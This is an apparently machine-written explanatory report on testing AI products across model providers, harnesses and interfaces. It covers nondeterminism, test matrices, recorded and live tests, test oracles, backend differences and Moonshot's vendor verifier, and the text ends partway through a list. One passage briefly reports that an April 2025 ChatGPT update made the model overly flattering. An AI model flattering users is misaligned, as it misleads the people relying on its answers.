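# Testing AI products before release across model providers and interfaces, and judging test coverage

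## What is tested before an AI product is released

An AI product is a trained model together with everything that connects it to a user: the servers and software that run it, the instructions and tools around it, and the screen or program people use to reach it. ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot are products, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are models. Companies test their products before each release to learn whether the new version does its job and whether it has broken something that used to work. All software companies do this, but AI products are harder to test because the same request can bring a different answer each time, and because users pick their own models, interfaces and settings, so one product may run in hundreds of variants at once.

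### From a request to an answer

A developer can use a coding assistant through several interfaces, such as a command-line tool, a code editor, a web chat or an API (application programming interface, which lets other programs send requests). The interfaces of one product often offer different options. In June, GitHub (2026) gave its assistant Copilot adjustable reasoning levels and a context window of one million tokens, but at first only in the VS Code editor, the command-line tool and the Copilot app. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the context window is the most text a model can take in at once.) Default settings can also change. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, the company lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding assistant from high to medium in March and reversed the decision about a month later,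 while the models stayed the same.

The harness is the product code around the model, behind the interface. A language model only produces text, so the harness has to open files and run commands. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) describes how Copilot's harness does this. It assembles a prompt from the system prompt (the product's standing instructions), the developer's message, the conversation so far and details of the open project, and it lists the available tools. When the model's output contains a tool call, the harness checks the arguments, runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. One message from the developer can start many rounds, and the loop usually ends when an output contains no tool call. If the history grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier rounds with a summary.

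The harness around a model, such as its system prompt and tools, can change while the model stays fixed, and small edits can matter. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that when an update made ChatGPT too flattering in April 2025, the company softened the effect with a new system prompt a day before it began to replace the model. In VS Code, a tester who picks a new model from the menu usually changes the harness as well. Claude models edit files with one tool and GPT models with another, and Claude Sonnet 4 gets a different system prompt from Claude 4.5.

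The harness sends the finished request to an API, sometimes through a gateway that forwards requests to one of several providers. This layer turns the request into the tokens that the model takes as input, and load balancing determines which servers handle it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports what engineers found in this layer when users complained about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They compared the raw tokens across months of API versions and found two extra newline characters around the tool descriptions, which turned out to be harmless. They also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn pieces of code on or off, largely to have fewer variables to investigate.

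The provider is the organisation whose servers answer the request, and it may not be the model's developer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, lists three routes to the same Claude models (Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI) and three families of chips that run them. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations. The inference backend is the software that runs on the chips and produces the output tokens. Each backend has its own numerical precision, compiler, caching and method for picking the next token.

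The last item is the weights, the numbers that training produced. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may put a new version of a model behind an old name without announcing it, so the same name does not guarantee the same model.

A configuration is one complete choice of model, provider, interface, tools and settings. A factor is anything that can vary between configurations, and its options are called values. For example, the interface is a factor, and the command line is one of its values.

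### Tests, oracles and failures

A test case is one task with defined inputs and a criterion for success, and a test suite is a collection of test cases. Each attempt at a task is a trial. An evaluation runs a set of tasks through a model or product and scores the results, usually as a rate.

A test oracle is whatever determines whether a result is acceptable. It can be a program that runs the generated code, a stored reference answer, a person, or a language model, which is then called a grader (some companies use "grader" for every kind of oracle). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends by saying a flight is booked. An oracle that checks only the conversation will pass the agent, but one that checks the database may find no reservation. Oracles can also fail correct work. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of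 reproducing research results, partly because the scoring marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the scoring and the tasks and made the harness less restrictive, the same model scored 95%. Few product changes move a score that far, so a surprising result is a reason to read the transcripts before blaming the product.

A regression is a behaviour that was acceptable before a change and is worse after it. Regression suites contain tasks the product already handles, and Anthropic advises that these tasks pass nearly 100% of the time, so that any drop stands out. Capability evaluations start with a low pass rate because they measure progress on tasks that are still hard.

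An interaction failure appears only when two or more factors take particular values together. Liu and Han (2026) report an example in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, for which they ran several models in three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes in Python projects. On the larger of their two task sets, Qwen3.8-27B's pass rate was 8 to 9 points lower in the OpenCode harness than in the other two. The lower rate was associated with answers that hit the output limit, which OpenCode does not continue. Neither the model nor the harness was weak by itself. Qwen did better in the other harnesses, and OpenCode's pass rate was within about two points of theirs when it ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Testing every harness with DeepSeek and every model in Claude Code would have missed the problem.

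### Why a pass is a rate

Some variation in a model's output is deliberate. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the backend turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoder uses those probabilities to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how likely the decoder is to draw less probable tokens. At temperature zero the decoder always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same input should always produce the same output.

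Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions inside the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that this is the main reason the answers differ. The lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 distinct completions. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to code that adds in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test,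 the deterministic version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally takes 26.

Identical requests can get different answers even without batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found divergence when requests were sent strictly one at a time. It came from the cache that lets a server reuse its work on the opening part of a prompt.

Agents add more sources of variation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe how one different token can lead to a different tool call, whose result then affects every later step. They also distinguish the sources of variation a tester can control from those a tester can't. Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes token sampling repeatable if the model, the prompt and the numerical conditions are also fixed. Web pages can still change and databases can still time out, so a tester needs recorded or simulated responses for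 those.

Test results can change substantially when the same configuration is rerun. Liu and Han reran unchanged configurations on the 45 hardest tasks of their benchmark, and a median of 13% of the tasks switched between pass and fail. A single pass on such a task is weak evidence that the product will pass again, so testers need repeated trials to estimate the probability *p* that it passes.

The figure to report depends on how the product will be used. If a user can try *k* times and needs only one success, the relevant figure is pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If every attempt has to work, it is pass^k, which is *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.75 and three independent attempts, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%. A team also cannot simply require every test to pass, because the chance of that falls as tests are added. If each of 100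 tasks passes independently 99% of the time, the whole suite passes in only about 37% of runs, even when no task has become less reliable.

Published results still do not always show how much scores vary between runs. GitHub compared Copilot's harness with those of the model vendors, running each combination of harness and model at least five times on TerminalBench 2.0 and reporting the spread. For its smaller benchmarks, however, it reported the best of five runs, which overstates what a user should expect from one attempt.

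### Testing the model and testing the product

This report covers testing AI products, which means sending tasks through the configurations that customers will use. Testing a model is different because it involves sending the model tasks through a standard setup and comparing its score with those of other models.

On average, the first kind of test may come close to standing in for the second. Liu and Han ran seven models repeatedly on the 45 hard tasks and found that no harness was reliably better on average, and that swapping harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. Other published comparisons suggest large harness effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a 9.5-point difference between two harnesses running Claude Opus 4.5. Liu and Han are sceptical of such figures because nearly all of them rest on single runs, and scores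 from ten runs of one unchanged setup can vary by up to 6 points.

Testing the product is still worthwhile because some combinations of model and harness depart from the average. OpenCode trailed with one Qwen model, as described above, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat the harness mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. An average would not have revealed either result. Harness effects may also differ between models outside programming. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses for compliance with banking conduct rules. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, was the most compliant of the four when a reviewing step checked its work (93.6% of cases correct) and the least compliant when it could reach the bank's policy only through search (82.1%). Another model showed no harness effect. With 156 cases per combination, the evidence that harness effects differ between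 models fell just short of the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.07), so the change in ranking is a reason for caution but not yet a settled finding.

Some teams have built test suites for their own products for this reason. The VS Code team's suite opens a project in the actual editor, sends one or more prompts and then checks what happened, including whether the agent used the editor's tools properly. Kasper considers public benchmarks a useful starting point for catching obvious regressions, but too different from what developers do in an editor to determine whether a model is ready.

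### The usual order of checks

Companies differ in the details, but a new version typically passes through these stages:

1. Unit tests check single pieces of ordinary code, such as the function that shortens a long conversation. End-to-end tests run the whole product through a scripted task.
2. Offline evaluations run sets of tasks without real users. GitHub has more than 4,000 offline tests for Copilot, most of which run automatically as part of its build process.
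3. In hands-on testing, experienced people use the candidate and judge how it behaves. At OpenAI they call these sessions "vibe checks", and for the most capable models or risky new features other testers also attack the system on purpose, a practice known as red teaming.
4. Staff use, or "dogfooding", means that employees do their daily work with the new version. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes collecting structured feedback at this stage on readability, trust and taste.
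5. A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users first. If errors or complaints rise, engineers can withdraw it before it reaches everyone.
6. An A/B test assigns some users to the old version and some to the new, and compares outcomes such as ratings or the amount of suggested code that people keep. It can take days or weeks to give a clear answer.

The last two stages involve real customers, so they come before general release but not before first customer use. The timing also varies. OpenAI describes small A/B tests before launch, while the VS Code team runs its A/B tests once a model is live.

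The stages also cover different configurations, and a product can pass all six while still containing configurations that nobody has tried. Unit tests may never call a model. Employees may use a different build from the public, and both Anthropic and OpenAI's Codex team responded to quality complaints by moving more staff onto the version customers had.

### A coding assistant with 1,080 configurations

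An invented coding assistant shows how quickly configurations multiply. It offers two models, one from three providers and the other from two, which makes five endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider). Five more factors vary independently:

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model-and-provider endpoint | first model at three providers, second model at two | 5 |
| Interface | command line, code editor, web chat, API | 4 |
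| Reasoning effort | low, medium, high | 3 |
| Tool set | built-in tools, built-in tools with web search, built-in tools with the user's own additions | 3 |
| Session state | new, long, resumed after an idle hour | 3 |
| Context size | standard, extended | 2 |

Multiplying 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 gives 1,080 configurations, before counting differences in what users type. The example is small by current standards, since GitHub counts more than 20 models in Copilot alone. Its most unusual value, a session resumed after an idle hour, comes from a real case. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, and the code for this had a bug.

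Running a small suite of 50 tasks five times in each of the 1,080 configurations would take 270,000 trials, many of them long, expensive agent sessions. Teams have to choose which configurations to run, and a well-chosen set can be far smaller than the full set.

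## Building a test suite for several providers and interfaces

A team deciding which configurations to run can start with a test matrix, a table with the product's features as rows and its endpoints or interfaces as columns. The team then tests each cell or marks it as unsupported.

Teams need a test matrix because a feature that works at one provider may fail at another. Kasper lists differences between the providers VS Code works with, including tool calls, structured output, reasoning controls, context limits and error behaviour. Gemini models, for instance, need reminders to call a tool instead of describing the call in prose. The host can matter even when the model is the same. Kiln AI's *I wrote 2000 LLM test cases so you don't have to* (2025) reports that Ollama, which runs models on the user's own computer, forces a model's output to be valid JSON, a standard text format for structured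 data. The same model on AWS or Fireworks may produce many JSON errors.

### Drawing up the matrix

Suppose the first model of the invented coding assistant runs at providers A, B and C, and the second at A and D. A small matrix might look like this:

| Feature | Model 1 at A | Model 1 at B | Model 1 at C | Model 2 at A | Model 2 at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | test | test | test | test | test |
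| Edit a file with a tool | test | test | unsupported | test | test |
| Return JSON | test | test | test | test | unsupported |
| Read a screenshot | test | test | test | unsupported | unsupported |
| Resume a session | test | test | test | test | test |

The table has 21 cells to test, which makes 84 tests across all four interfaces, or 81 if the command line can't accept images. The team writes only five tests, one per feature, and leaves the endpoint and interface as parameters. The testing framework then runs each test once for every supported combination. When the team adds an endpoint, it adds a column to the table, and the existing five tests run on the new endpoint too.

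Teams usually decide which cells to mark unsupported by reading providers' documentation or trying the feature. *Record-Replay System*, part of the documentation for the open-source AI server OGX, has a small table of this kind for Amazon Bedrock, showing that chat works at the endpoint OGX uses but tool calling does not. Once a cell is marked unsupported, it no longer gets tested. If an engineer adds the mark because a test failed, a defect gets recorded as a limitation. If the provider later adds the feature, nobody finds out. A team can guard against both problems by retrying the unsupported cells before each release.

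The matrix's 81 runs also leave the reasoning effort, tool set and context size at their defaults, so they cover only a small part of the assistant's 1,080 configurations. Choosing combinations of these settings requires different methods.

### Live tests at Kiln

Kiln AI makes a free tool for comparing models. In July 2025, its test suite had 2,631 cases, of which 2,596 came from running 11 tests on each of 236 model-provider pairs. The tests send real requests and check features such as structured output, reasoning and synthetic data generation. The results go into a configuration file, which the app uses to suggest models for a task and warn users about models that probably won't work.

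Each run of the suite makes thousands of calls to AI services, so Kiln runs it about once a week and before each release rather than after every code change. Kiln also skips tests for features that a provider is known not to support. Ordinary test runs leave out the paid tests, which a developer has to start by hand.

The live calls catch changes that Kiln did not make. The company regularly sees providers get worse at something or withdraw a model, so it doesn't consider testing once enough. But if a provider breaks a feature the day after a weekly run, Kiln may not notice for six days. Kiln also can't test some cells, because the largest open models need about a terabyte of memory to run in Ollama.

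A bigger weakness is that the suite doesn't measure pass rates. Kiln's developer would like to make dozens of calls per test and set a minimum pass rate, but hasn't done so because of the cost. A model that returns broken JSON one time in ten will pass a single-call test 90% of the time.

### Stored responses at TanStack AI

TanStack AI is a library that lets programmers use several AI providers through one set of functions. Tuzlak (2026), in *How We Test TanStack AI Across 7 Providers on Every PR*, describes a suite of 137 tests that covers 17 features and seven providers. It runs on every pull request (a proposed code change that others can review before it is added), takes about two minutes and needs no paid access to any provider. Coverage is uneven, with 38 tests for tool calling and only three for reasoning. Each test looks up whether the provider supports the feature and skips itself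 if not.

The suite replaces the providers with a mock server called aimock. A browser automation tool opens a test app, goes to a page such as the one for chatting with OpenAI, and enters a message. The library's OpenAI adapter, which translates between the library and OpenAI's API, builds its request as usual, but the request goes to aimock. Aimock looks up the message in a file of stored responses, called fixtures, and returns the match. A tool-calling fixture holds a sequence of responses, the first with the tool call and the second with the text that follows the tool's result. Developers can write fixtures by hand or record them from a real API.

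This catches mistakes in the library's own code. If someone changes how the library reads streamed responses and breaks tool calls for Anthropic's models, the suite fails before the change is merged. A mock can also produce failures on demand, so testers don't have to wait for a real provider to fail. CopilotKit's *aimock* can return server errors, malformed JSON and connections that drop halfway through a response, each with a probability the tester sets.

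These tests don't run a model, however, so they can't show whether a model performs its task. Tuzlak criticises ordinary mocks for testing a developer's assumptions about an API instead of the API itself. The same criticism applies to TanStack's fixtures once a provider changes its responses. The published examples also select a fixture by the user's message and its place in the sequence, so a developer could delete half the system prompt and still get the same answer. The browser tests use an app built for testing, so they don't cover the interfaces that the library's customers build.

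### What recorded and live tests can detect

A test's result depends on the product's code and the provider's response. Replaying a recorded response keeps the provider's part constant, so the same code gets the same result every time, and a new failure almost certainly comes from a change to the code or the test. But recorded tests can't catch changes the provider makes. If a provider starts sending tool arguments in a new format, the coding assistant may break for every customer using that provider while its recorded tests keep passing.

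A live test would fail the next time it ran. It would also fail now and then because of a rate limit, an outage or an unlucky sample from the model, and an engineer would have to work out which of these had happened.

Recorded tests differ in how strictly they match a request to a recording. OGX computes a fingerprint of the whole request, so adding a line break to the end of "Hello world" requires a new recording. If no recording matches, the test fails. This strictness is meant to help developers notice when a request has changed, but it also means that every edit to a system prompt makes recordings unusable. Looser matching needs less upkeep but hides such edits. Even strict matching checks only what the product sends, so it would not have found the stray newlines in Codex's prompts, which came from the provider's API layer.

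Recordings also go out of date, and teams have found two ways to deal with this. One is to record continuously. *Larger Testing*, Graves's chapter in a 2020 book about engineering at Google, describes a large test that runs after code is merged, calls the real services and saves the traffic. Before merging, engineers run a smaller test that replays the saved traffic. If their change alters the requests so much that nothing matches, they run the large test themselves to make a new recording.

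The other way is to check the mock against the live API. aimock's *Live API Drift Detection* describes a daily run of about 25 calls to the cheapest models, which costs less than 15 cents a week. The run compares the real response with the mock's response and with the format that the provider's software library expects. If the real response matches the library but not the mock, the mock is out of date. If it matches neither, the provider has probably changed its API before updating its library. The real response differs from the mock in both cases, so the library is needed to tell them apart.

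There is little reason to skip such a check at that price, but it compares only the fields in a response and their types, so a model that has become worse at programming would pass. The live calls go to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so four of TanStack's seven providers have no check of their own. In March 2026, aimock's developers also had to rely on documentation alone for one Google protocol, because every model that used it rejected text-only requests.

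### A layered suite

Larger products use both kinds of test, in different parts of their test suites. GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, has AI features on its website, in code editors and in copies that customers run on their own servers. GitLab's *Testing AI features* requires developers to use mock providers in all unit tests. Integration tests also use mocks, to check that the product builds its requests correctly and handles different responses and errors. Browser tests use mocks too, and focus on ordinary successful use.

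Only a few end-to-end tests call real providers, because these tests are slow and fail when a provider has an outage. They check things GitLab controls, such as the chatbot's name, rather than the wording of its answers. GitLab runs a small number of them continuously against its staging site (a private copy of the service) and its public site. Before important milestones, people also try the features by hand to find problems outside the expected uses.

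GitLab's guide also shows how the mock for its agents can fail unnoticed. The mock parses the whole prompt as XML, so a stray "<" or "&" in the code under review makes it return placeholder text instead of the scripted response. A test that checks only whether the new AI code reviewer was assigned can also pass without starting the new agent. If a customer with a certain licence hasn't consented to the new reviewer, the assignment still succeeds, but an older service does the review. GitLab's test waits for the agent's run to finish and for the review to appear.

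Companies disagree about when to run live models. Block, the payments company behind the goose agent, excludes them from its automatic checks as too expensive, slow and unreliable, and runs its benchmarks on demand (*Testing Pyramid for AI Agents*). The VS Code team wants benchmark results before it accepts any change that could affect the agent's behaviour. A developer labels the pull request, and an automated process builds that version, benchmarks it and posts a link to the results. GitLab's *Evaluation runner* similarly sets up the main and changed versions of the product for an evaluation. Mullen and Gunderman (2026) at Google advise against blocking a change because of a single noisy run, and prefer to track pass rates across large batches (*The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*).

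The choice between recorded and live tests probably depends on the change. Recorded tests are enough for most fixes to the code that reads responses. They can't show whether a new system prompt makes the model behave better or worse, so several live runs seem worth the cost before a prompt change goes in.

Live tests also need to run for a while before a team can rely on them. Gemini CLI's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide*, for contributors to Google's command-line agent, tells them to label new tests "usually passes" and to promote a test to "always passes" only after nightly runs have shown that it is stable. The guide also asks authors to run a new test at least three times first, but three passes are weak evidence of stability, because a test that passes 80% of the time will pass three times in a row about half the time.

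For the coding assistant, a suite along these lines could have five layers:

| Layer | Source of the responses | When it runs | Likely causes of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, including provider errors | Handwritten mocks | Every code change | The assistant's own code |
| Matrix tests in every interface | Recordings | Every pull request | The assistant's own code, or a request that needs a new recording |
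| Format check | A few cheap live calls per endpoint | Daily | A changed API or an outdated recording |
| Live matrix tests | Real models, five attempts per cell | Weekly and before release | The provider, the model, the code or chance |
| Evaluations on complete tasks | Real models, repeated runs | Nightly, and when a prompt, tool or model changes | Worse behaviour or a faulty oracle |

The weekly layer would need 81 × 5 = 405 live runs, far fewer than the 270,000 trials needed to test every configuration. Teams may want to add the environment where the agent's commands run as a factor. Gemini CLI's *Integration tests* can run without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what commands can access) or in either of two kinds of sandbox.

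Most of the evidence that such layers work comes from companies' descriptions of their own practice. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines recorded traces, mocked models and automatic checks in a similar way, but its evaluation is qualitative and doesn't measure how many more defects a team finds with these methods.

### Choosing a test oracle

Every layer needs an oracle, and each kind of oracle makes its own kind of mistake.

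An exact-match test compares the result with a stored answer, character by character. This works well for output from ordinary code. For example, when a user resumes a session in the coding assistant, a test can check that the harness builds exactly the expected request. Exact matching is a poor way to test text from a model, because it fails every correct answer worded differently from the stored one. The Gemini CLI project tells contributors not to check the agent's prose at all.

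A schema check covers only structure. When the assistant calls its editing tool, the check can confirm that the call is valid JSON and contains a file path and some new text, but it will also pass a call that edits the wrong file. If the backend forces output into the right format, as Ollama does, a perfect score is no evidence that the model understood the task.

Testers can also check what the agent did. A test might require the assistant to run the project's tests after changing a file, or to search the web when a developer asks about the latest version of a library. Such assertions can fail correct work when there is more than one good way to do a task. For example, a test that requires the editing tool fails an assistant that makes the same fix with a shell command. Mullen and Gunderman therefore use strict assertions for simple tasks and judge the outcome in complicated ones. Even a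 check based on the task's rules can fail a good result. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

A test that checks only that something did not happen, such as that the assistant deleted no files, will pass if the assistant does nothing. Gemini CLI avoids this by requiring each test to assert at least one tool call.

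A team can test a new release of the assistant against the old one without stored answers, by giving both the same tasks and looking at the differences. Graves says this may be the most common kind of large test at Google. A person there reviews the differences, because the old version may be the one that is wrong. Google also compares a version with itself to see how much of the difference is noise. With a language model, nearly every answer will differ in wording, so comparing pass rates makes more sense than comparing the text.

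Even a real difference between two models' results can have a misleading cause, such as a defect in the test harness. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that seemed much better than its predecessor. An Anthropic engineer read the transcripts and found that the newer model habitually limited how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After the engineer fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

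Metamorphic testing checks a relation between two or more results without knowing the right answer to any of them. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) illustrates it with squaring: a number and its negative must have the same square, whatever that square is. In general, if a relation *R*ᵢ holds between the inputs, a relation *R*ₒ must hold between the outputs:

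*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

For the coding assistant, *x*₁ could be a project with a bug and *x*₂ the same project with one variable renamed throughout. The assistant should fix the bug about as often in both versions. A tester can apply the relation to thousands of projects without writing any reference answers. But the relation gives a false alarm if the old variable name was a useful hint, and it misses the fault if the assistant gets both versions wrong.

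*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) tried 36 such relations on GPT-4 and two other models that are now old. Over about 560,000 tests, the relations failed to hold 18% of the time on average. The researchers checked 937 of these violations by hand and found that many were false alarms. Checking outputs against labelled answers found more faults overall, though the relations caught some that the labels had missed. Random variation was not a major problem on this study's language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but it is likely to matter more for coding agents on hard tasks.

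Some qualities need human judgement. Experienced programmers, unlike a schema check, can rate whether the assistant's explanation of a bug would help a colleague. Their reviews are slow and expensive, though, and they may disagree. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it, which is unlikely when the instructions are vague.

A grader can apply the same criteria to thousands of explanations at much lower cost. Its verdicts vary from run to run, so Block runs its grader three times and takes the majority verdict, with a fourth run if all three differ. Voting reduces random errors but doesn't correct a consistent bias. If the grader rates long explanations too highly, it will probably do so in all three runs. Teams need to compare its verdicts with those of human experts, especially when looking for rare failures, because even a small rate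 of grader errors can hide them.

Many evaluations combine several oracles. In an example from Anthropic, an agent has to fix a login system that accepts empty passwords. The full version runs tests on empty and missing passwords, scans the code for errors, looks for the right entry in the security log, checks which tools the agent used and has a grader rate the code's quality. Anthropic says that most coding evaluations need only the tests and the grader. If the agent must satisfy every oracle, adding more of them can cause more correct work to be rejected. If each of five oracles independently rejects 2% of correct work, together they reject almost 10%. A weighted average can reduce these rejections, but it also lets a good mark for code quality make up for a login that still accepts an empty password.

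## Whether the same model behaves the same at different providers

The coding assistant's test matrix has three columns for the first model, one for each provider that hosts it. If the model behaved the same at all three, the team could run its live tests at one provider and drop the other two columns. Whether that is safe depends on what counts as the same behavior.

### Three grades of equivalence

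The strictest grade of sameness is identical tokens, where both providers always return the same text for the same input, settings and random seed. The second is an identical output distribution, where for every input *x* and every possible answer *y*, the probability *P*(*y* | *x*) at one provider equals *Q*(*y* | *x*) at the other. The loosest is equal performance on a task, where answers from both providers pass the test oracle equally often.

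In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, nearly all the answers about Richard Feynman continued with "Queens, New York", and a few with "New York City". If a second provider gave both continuations in the same proportions, the distributions would match at that point, though any two answers might differ. If it split evenly between them, the distributions would differ, but a test that accepts either birthplace would still pass every answer.

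A product team needs the third grade, on its own tasks and with its own tools. A developer who wants a bug fixed doesn't mind if provider B words the explanation differently. The team should compare results task by task as well as on average, because the model can pass 90% of tasks at both providers but fail different ones at each.

Testers usually cannot check from outside whether two providers return identical tokens. Even one endpoint may return different tokens when a request is repeated, and some providers don't allow the settings that would reduce this variation. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that one provider rejects temperature zero and accepts only 0.6. Two providers gave no information about their rate limits, so a tester could not estimate server load, which affects the tokens by changing batch sizes.

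Testers can collect many answers from each endpoint and compare the distributions. *AgentProv* (2026) describes one such method, Model Equality Testing. It measures how far apart two sets of answers are, character by character or token by token, and tests whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. The method needs only text, but it can flag differences that no customer would care about. If it finds no difference, the sample may have been too small. *AgentProv* also says that text is a weak signal for agents, because many APIs return only the tool call and the provider's own prompts can change the wording.

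Some audits check only whether an endpoint runs the advertised model. *AgentProv* cites a study of companies that resell access to well-known models, in which 45.8% of 24 endpoints failed an identity check. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that an endpoint can pass and still answer less accurately than the official one, and lists wrong settings, a shortened context window and silent edits to the prompt as possible reasons. Price did not predict which endpoints were less accurate.

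### What the backend changes by itself

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured the effect of the inference backend alone. They ran five open models through five backends (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) and a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library, with the same weights, prompts and GPU each time. They set the temperature to zero, sent one request at a time so that batching could not affect the results, and averaged over twelve seeds. The table gives the gap in points between the best and worst of the six setups.

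| Model | GPQA (science) | GSM8K (school maths) | SimpleQA (facts) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.6 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The median gap is about 3.3 points, and only two of the 20 exceed 9. The largest is for the DeepSeek model, which scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference and 61.9% with Ollama. The two gave different answers to more than 360 of the 1,319 questions (27%). The share of answers that differed was often larger than the difference in scores, because changing the backend corrects some answers while introducing errors in others.

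Two of Ollama's defaults account for much of the largest gap. Ollama put an extra start-of-text token before the prompt, even though the researchers had supplied the prompt in full. Removing that token raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely to appear again once they have been used. This interferes with step-by-step arithmetic, where the same numbers have to recur, and switching it off raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the whole gap, so they probably overlap. Neither default affected Qwen3 4B's overall score, so a team that tested Ollama only with that model would have missed the problem.

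Other differences came from speed optimisations that change the order or precision of calculations. Turning off the cache for repeated prompt openings raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points in Ollama but lowered it by half a point in llama.cpp. Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimisation that consistently helped or hurt, and no backend that was best for every model and benchmark.

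The smaller gaps might not hold up on new questions. GPQA has only 198 questions, so a gap of 3.5 points is a net difference of seven questions. The gaps are mostly not rerun noise, because most setups scored exactly the same with every seed at temperature zero. The 8.9-point gap between backends in how often the DeepSeek model complied with harmful requests also deserves a follow-up before anyone bases a policy on it.

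The study tested models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models have, and it did not test hosted services. Hosted services add batching, changing hardware and routing, which could widen the gaps. But a company that sells access to a model has more reason to check its defaults than the developers of a free program for personal computers. The maths gaps barely changed at a temperature of 0.7 or on a different GPU, so they do not depend on one artificial setting.

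### The Kimi vendor verifier

After users complained about unreliable tool calls, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open Kimi models, built a test for copies of its models hosted by other providers. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends a provider 4,000 fixed requests, each with a conversation and a list of available tools, and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API. Half of the requests are public. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* is a version of the test in an evaluation toolkit. In one sample, the model can search the web or fetch a page during a rambling chat about wallpaper and scarcity. Moonshot's API called no tool, so a provider's copy should not call one either.

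The first comparison covers only whether each response calls a tool. Precision is the share of the provider's tool calls made on requests where the official API also called a tool. Recall is the share of the official API's tool calls made on requests where the provider also called one. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports the rates from one run of the test with a Kimi K2 model on the vLLM backend. They correspond to these counts:

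| | Official API called a tool | Official API did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM called a tool | 1,086 | 239 | 1,325 |
| vLLM did not | 188 | 2,487 | 2,675 |
| Total | 1,274 | 2,726 | 4,000 |

Precision is 1,086 / 1,325, or 82.0%, and recall is 1,086 / 1,274, or 85.2%, which gives an F1 of 83.6%. When repeated runs of the official API on this model were compared with each other, the average F1 was 84%, so Moonshot AI accepts anything above 80%. For another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the official API's average was 76% and the threshold is 73%.

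Both precision and recall are necessary. When Moonshot AI tested K2 Thinking in November 2025, the provider Chutes called a tool in 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, against 1,958 for the official API. Chutes's F1 of 68.1% implies a recall of about 98% but a precision of only about 52%. F1's useful range is also narrower than it looks, because a broken copy that called a tool on every request would still have an F1 of about 66% on this test, only seven points below the threshold.

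The next check validates the arguments of the provider's tool calls against each tool's schema. In the vLLM run, 1,007 of 1,325 calls were valid, or 76%. This check catches different faults from the first. In the November results for the older K2 model, all 1,042 of Groq's calls were valid but its F1 was only 69.5%, while Together passed the F1 threshold with 72% of its calls valid. Neither check measures whether a call was useful, so a search for the wrong thing counts as a match if the official API also called some tool.

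Moonshot later put this test inside a longer one. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the Kimi K2.6 model, lists six checks:

1. A parameter check comes first, and a provider has to pass it before continuing.
2. OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, takes about five minutes and shows whether image input works at all.
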